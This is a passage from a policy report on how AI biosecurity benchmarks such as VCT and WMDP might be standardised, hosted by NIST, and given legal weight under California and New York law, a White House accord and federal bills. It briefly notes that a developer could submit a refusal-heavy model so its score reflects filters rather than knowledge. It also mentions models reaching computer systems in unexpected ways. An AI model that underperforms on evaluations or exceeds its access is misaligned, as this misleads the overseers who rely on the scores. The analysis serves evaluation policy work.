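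### NIST AI 800-3 and the meaning of a score

The statistical companion to this work is NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes two meanings of a model's accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

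Let *pⱼ* be the probability that a model answers question *j* correctly on any one attempt. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *pⱼ* over the *n* questions in the test, and generalised accuracy is its average over the whole population. If a tester runs each question *K* times, the standard errors are roughly

benchmark accuracy: √( *w* / (*nK*) )

generalised accuracy: √( (*b* + *w*/*K*) / *n* )

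where *w* measures how inconsistent the model is on a single question and *b* measures how much *pⱼ* varies from one question to another.

A model that scores 44 percent on 322 questions might always get the same 142 right and the rest wrong. In that case *w* is zero and a single run gives its exact benchmark accuracy, but its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by about 5.4 points either way, however many times the test is repeated. If the model instead has a 44 percent chance of answering each question correctly, *b* is zero, and ten runs cut the margins on both accuracies from 5.4 points to 1.7.

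Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes two tasks from the public benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. One task was word problems about small tables, and the other was logic puzzles. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic puzzle, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next, a difference the average alone doesn't show.

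Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An official who wants to know whether a new model understands virology better than an old one needs to compare generalised accuracy, which has a wider margin of error. The official also has to consider which population the questions represent. SecureBio left out the virology it considered too hazardous, so strictly speaking, VCT results generalise only to other questions that SecureBio would have accepted, not to everything an attacker might ask.

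Keller and colleagues used data from 22 models on three public benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, none of which is a hazardous-knowledge test. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that the question writers assigned was only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. Experts writing biosecurity questions may be equally poor at guessing which ones will challenge a model.

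### Towards a standard for testing

NIST is also trying to move this material into the formal standards system. In March 2025 it announced a pilot of "zero drafts", early texts meant to speed up AI standards and let more people contribute to them. Testing and evaluation is one of the first two topics. In its *Outline* for that draft, NIST asks reviewers how the text would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance on AI testing. It puts specific test methods in an appendix because they are so diverse and, in some cases, immature. A named biology benchmark would be even more specific, so it is unlikely to appear in the main text.

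A newer draft, NIST AI 200-2, goes further in this direction. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, coordinates the US private standards system. NIST took comments on the draft until October 6, 2026.

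This work would make evaluations better documented but not necessarily more alike, because two laboratories could follow every practice and still give a model different biology questions.

### AILuminate and AITE

A consortium could instead agree on the test itself. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, has members who can negotiate a shared benchmark, so it is closer than the Center for AI Safety or SecureBio to the kind of organisation the EU's alternative route is meant for. It would still have to meet the conditions on openness, consensus and maintenance.

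AILuminate would not replace WMDP or VCT, however, because it tests how a model responds to dangerous requests, not the knowledge it contains. Such a test is easier to agree on because companies, regulators and customers can all accept that a chatbot should not help with a weapon, and the prompts need not contain any difficult biology. A test of dangerous knowledge requires an answer key, which is the sensitive part. An ISO standard based on AILuminate would therefore measure refusals and other safe behaviour, but not the knowledge available from an open-weight model once a user has removed its safeguards.

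In the road map for its new testing programme, AITE, NIST (2026) offers to act as a neutral host for tests that use unreleased data. An outside organisation supplies a dataset and a task, and companies or researchers submit models. NIST runs the models, scores them all in the same way and publishes the results by name, with measures of uncertainty. Hiding the data keeps the answers out of the models' training, and NIST says it also allows tests on data "where public distribution is undesired".

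That phrase could describe VCT's questions, but the programme is new and its first tasks cover other subjects. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, these are quantum dots, genomics data and video events. The genomics task concerns biology but is not described as a test of weapons risk. The programme launched with three tests and results from a single model. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests, and in the early phases it will choose those that are easiest to add and likely to have the most impact.

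A biosecurity test would need special arrangements in at least four respects:

- **Access to the data.** NIST wants datasets that are inaccessible to others. SecureBio has licensed evaluations to AI companies, so it might have to contribute the part that it keeps entirely to itself, or write new questions.
- **Security.** NIST protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that is not secret. This may be adequate for standard virology technique but not for questions that SecureBio judged too hazardous to include.
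- **Publication.** A public leaderboard would show attackers which models know the most about viruses. NIST could instead give the scores only to governments and developers, but this would require an exception to the programme's rules.
- **Safeguards.** Participation is voluntary, and a developer could submit a version that refuses most biology questions. The score would then reflect the filters and not the model's knowledge.

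Hosting a test also differs from reviewing it, because NIST would ensure that every model was given the same test under the same conditions without certifying that the test measured danger. NIST states that its reports are not endorsements and that results on the current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

### Is formal review worth it?

One reason to review these benchmarks is that people now use the scores to make decisions. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of safety tests for small language models, notes that the EU AI Act, NIST's general framework for AI risk and China's rules for generative AI do not mandate a specific benchmark. But it argues that if officials use scores to judge compliance or choose products, the scores must reflect the properties they are supposed to measure. A research team can reasonably publish an imperfect test and improve it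 later, but when that test helps decide whether a company needs outside evaluators, the people affected deserve a way to challenge it.

Reviewers might well find errors. Princeton University researchers found scoring mistakes in τ-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents. Models were marked wrong on tasks they had solved, which made them look overconfident. On a corrected subset of the tasks, almost every model predicted its own success more accurately. VCT may have a similar weakness, because SecureBio saw a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with its answer key. Outsiders cannot tell whether the models or the key were correct, but an appeals process would require someone other than SecureBio to find out.

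The most serious objection to formal standardization is that it is slow. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on VCT about a year after the test came out. NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary document that a single agency can finish, was still a draft more than a year after its second version. A consensus standard also has to satisfy companies, governments and other groups, and under the EU's rules, national standards bodies would have to vote again on every revision. By the time they adopted a set of questions, the leading models might all score close to the maximum, and the formal status would make the outdated test harder to abandon. NIST has launched a project to accelerate AI standards, which suggests that it thinks the normal process is too slow.

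The openness of standards bodies creates another problem, because they circulate drafts, keep records and let any interested party take part. A virology test that went through this process would soon be in the training data of new models. Some questions could also help an attacker, if only by showing which problems experts consider decisive.

Both objections apply much more strongly to standardising the questions than to standardising the method. A school examination board publishes its syllabus, marking rules and grade boundaries, but not next year's questions. A biosecurity standard could likewise specify the subjects that a test must cover, who may write and check the questions, how to score them, how to set a human baseline and when to retire the test. All of this could go through an open process. The questions would stay private, and their owner could replace them without a vote.

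A standard with a public method and a private set of questions could plausibly qualify under US policy. When agencies judge whether a standard is available enough to use, the Office of Management and Budget asks them to consider free read-only access, cost, the public's need for access, and whether the developer can provide a plain summary. Falling short on one of these is not by itself a reason to reject a standard.

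An independent reviewer would still have to check the questions, because a sound method does not guarantee a correct answer key. A panel with the right security arrangements could inspect a random sample. If it checked 60 of VCT's original 322 questions and found no errors, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the answers in the whole test were wrong. This modest check would be informative because errors in 5 percent of the key could move a model's score by as much as 5 points, about the same as the test's margin of error.

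Choosing the panel would be difficult because few people are qualified to judge these questions, and many of them have written questions for SecureBio or work for the companies whose models are tested. The standing expert group proposed in the study for the Joint Research Centre would face the same shortage. A mixed panel that declared its members' interests would be less independent than envisaged in the American criteria, but it would give VCT an outside check and could finish in weeks. WMDP needs no such panel because its questions are public and any expert can already check them for mistakes.

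## Could a benchmark gain legal force without being formally adopted?

A benchmark could gain legal force without being formally adopted. Lawmakers can ask companies to consider accepted practice without specifying what it is. If most AI companies then report the same test, a regulator may expect a company that leaves it out to explain why. California and New York have passed laws that could work this way, but neither law mentions a test by name, and no regulator or court appears to have penalised a company for omitting a biology benchmark. The more immediate possibility is that a company binds itself to run a test by including that commitment in a document that the law requires it to follow.

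### What California and New York require

California's governor signed *SB 53* on September 29, 2025, and New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that December. In March 2026, she signed changes she had negotiated to the act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

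Both laws place their main duties on large developers, defined as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. With every new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card, the technical document that companies usually release with a model, can serve as this report. Companies already publish biology scores in model cards, so those scores now appear in documents with a legal function.

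| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the company "handles" each topic |
| Outside practice to incorporate | "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" | The same, without the hyphen |
| Matching best practice in the report on a model | "encouraged, but not required" | No such clause |
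| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Named biology test | None | None |

Neither law defines "industry-consensus best practices". The phrase is looser than "consensus standard" because it requires no set procedure for reaching consensus. The duty is also weak. A California developer has to describe how it approaches best practices, and could arguably do so by explaining that it considers no public biology benchmark good enough to use. The "encouraged, but not required" clause also makes it harder to argue that a California company breaks the law by leaving a popular test out of its report. New York's law has no such clause and requires more detail, so its officials have slightly more room to argue that such an omission is a violation.

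New York came closer to regulating individual tests in the original version of its law. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, that version required companies to record the specific tests used on a model and their results, in enough detail for a third party to replicate the tests. Officials could have used these records to compare companies test by test. The amended act doesn't include this requirement.

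The definition of catastrophic risk may matter more to these benchmarks than the wording on best practice. In both states, the definition covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. VCT compares models with practising virologists, so an official looking for evidence of expert-level help might well use it, despite the gap between written answers and practical help.

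The definition also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in "a substantially similar form". A high WMDP score is therefore weak evidence of catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because much of what WMDP tests is in published research. A high VCT score is stronger evidence, since the test's answers are hard to find by searching.

### From common practice to legal duty

For a benchmark to gain legal force through custom, four things would have to happen:

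| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A law refers to accepted practice | Observed in both states |
| Companies publish the same few benchmarks | Observed in 2025, when Ho and Berg found three in common use; less clear now |
| Someone with authority treats those benchmarks as best practice | Not observed for biology tests |
| An auditor, regulator or court treats an omission as a departure from best practice | Conjecture |

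The state laws contain a precedent for the third step, though it concerns frameworks rather than tests. California's legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. They then made frameworks compulsory. New York's legislators adopted almost the same finding. A voluntary practice became a legal duty only because legislators voted for it. The conjecture is that something similar could happen to benchmarks without a vote.

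A regulator would find the fourth step difficult. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and departing from best practice is not on the list of violations. The attorney general would have to argue that a framework was not a "compliant document" because it omitted a test that everyone else used. New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. The office might require companies to list their tests by name. Requiring a score on a particular test would be formal adoption, the highest of the four levels of official use.

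A court could also become involved through a negligence suit, because both laws leave companies' duties under other laws in place. People harmed in an attack who sued a developer would have to show that it had not taken reasonable care. American courts generally accept an industry's custom as evidence of what care is reasonable, but don't treat it as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), for example, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them.

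A plaintiff could cite the lack of a VCT result as evidence of carelessness, and a developer that had run VCT could not defend itself just by showing that it followed industry custom. The plaintiff would also have to show that the omission contributed to the harm, which would be hard because running the test could have prevented the harm only if the company would have acted on the result.

### Promises that a company makes itself

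A benchmark can gain legal force without any of this if a company puts it in its own framework. Both states require large developers to comply with their frameworks and can penalise them if they don't. Suppose a company writes that it will run PathQuiz, the invented test, on every new model before release. PathQuiz is then an enforceable requirement for that company, and the attorney general can sue if the company skips it even once, although no official has chosen or reviewed the test.

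The company can drop the promise fairly easily by publishing the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less for larger ones. Even so, a cautious lawyer would probably advise against naming a test at all, because a promise to "assess biological capabilities with suitable evaluations" is much harder to break.

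Scores could also become evidence under the two laws' bans on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company announced that its model was far from expert level in virology, but the model had outscored every expert on VCT in an unpublished result, the attorney general could use the score against the company. Both laws exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, so the company might reply that it had honestly given little weight to a written test. A court would only need to decide whether the result was relevant, not whether VCT was an industry standard.

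Both states can formally give federal guidance legal effect, but only for the reporting of serious incidents. State officials can designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A company that chooses to follow the document then breaks state law if it fails to meet those standards. Officials have no comparable power to make NIST's advice on benchmarks a requirement.

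### The White House Accord and its auditors

Auditors may have to decide what counts as adequate biology testing before any court does. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team that verifies them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The controls should cover biosecurity and chemical threats, among other risks. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

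In December the companies agreed to two deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

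Neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor the White House statement that Reuters quotes mentions a biological test. The statement is more specific about models that gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways, so the first audits may focus on such access.

Industry custom could shape the audits because a company could hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are in place. The auditor will need something to judge the controls against, and the tests the other five companies use would be an obvious starting point. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they agreed on a list of biology tests at those meetings, the list would be an industry consensus, and California and New York could expect large developers to address it in their frameworks. A benchmark on the list would then have some legal weight through a voluntary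 agreement and two state laws, even if none of them mentioned it. No published account describes the companies drawing up such a list.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits starting in 2030, which would have given a young auditing industry time to grow. The audits would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties and report how much those third parties were involved.

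### Who may evaluate under the federal proposals

Congress could settle who does the testing without specifying the tests. The main bill before it is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Under this draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would not need a licence.

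Anthropic's rule would let AI companies pay their evaluators, provided that the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". An organisation such as SecureBio, which earns licence fees from AI companies, could therefore probably register. The EU Code, by contrast, requires outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the company they test. Anthropic's rule would prevent only the most obvious conflict of interest, because evaluators would still want repeat business.

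The evaluator provisions that Bot Mutiny describes name no benchmark and would rely on the evaluator's judgement. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a mass-casualty biological attack would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. A VCT score alone could hardly establish an imminent risk, so evaluators would need other evidence and could choose the tests that produced it.

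*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. That criticism concerns the government's powers and does not address how the FRONTIER Act would treat particular tests. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who replied that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law.

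Anthropic's draft would also override some state AI laws, which could remove the state wording on best practice. Congress could instead copy that wording. A lawyer at DLA Piper said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the two state laws might become "a de facto federal standard". In that case, the duty to publish frameworks and reports would spread, along with the undefined phrase about best practice.

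The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would rather have industry practice become law explicitly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes letting federal agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards, which could draw on best practices that emerge from the industry's own commitments. A benchmark would then become compulsory only after an official decision that someone was answerable for.

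### Why custom may not settle on one test

Drafters have a good reason to leave tests out of laws, since a named test can go out of date long before anyone amends the law. California's legislators expected other parts of SB 53 to age, so they required a state department to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The department has no similar duty for tests because the law contains none.

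A test can become customary despite general wording, but companies' diverging choices may prevent this. In late 2026, for example, Beam's developers reported only part of VCT, while OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 included a simulated laboratory test. If every company reports a different mixture of public questions, private questions and simulated work, an auditor will struggle to identify a common practice that any of them has departed from. Both states also allow companies to redact their published documents to protect public safety or trade secrets, which makes common practice harder to see.

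A benchmark's age also weakens the case for treating its omission as a fault. A company that no longer runs WMDP can reply that the test has become too easy, and running only WMDP would look worse than not running it.

The move to private tests could still create a custom based on who supplies a test rather than its content. If most developers came to use the same few suppliers, such as SecureBio, auditors might begin to expect an assessment from one of them. Testing a model only in-house could then be harder to justify than leaving out VCT.
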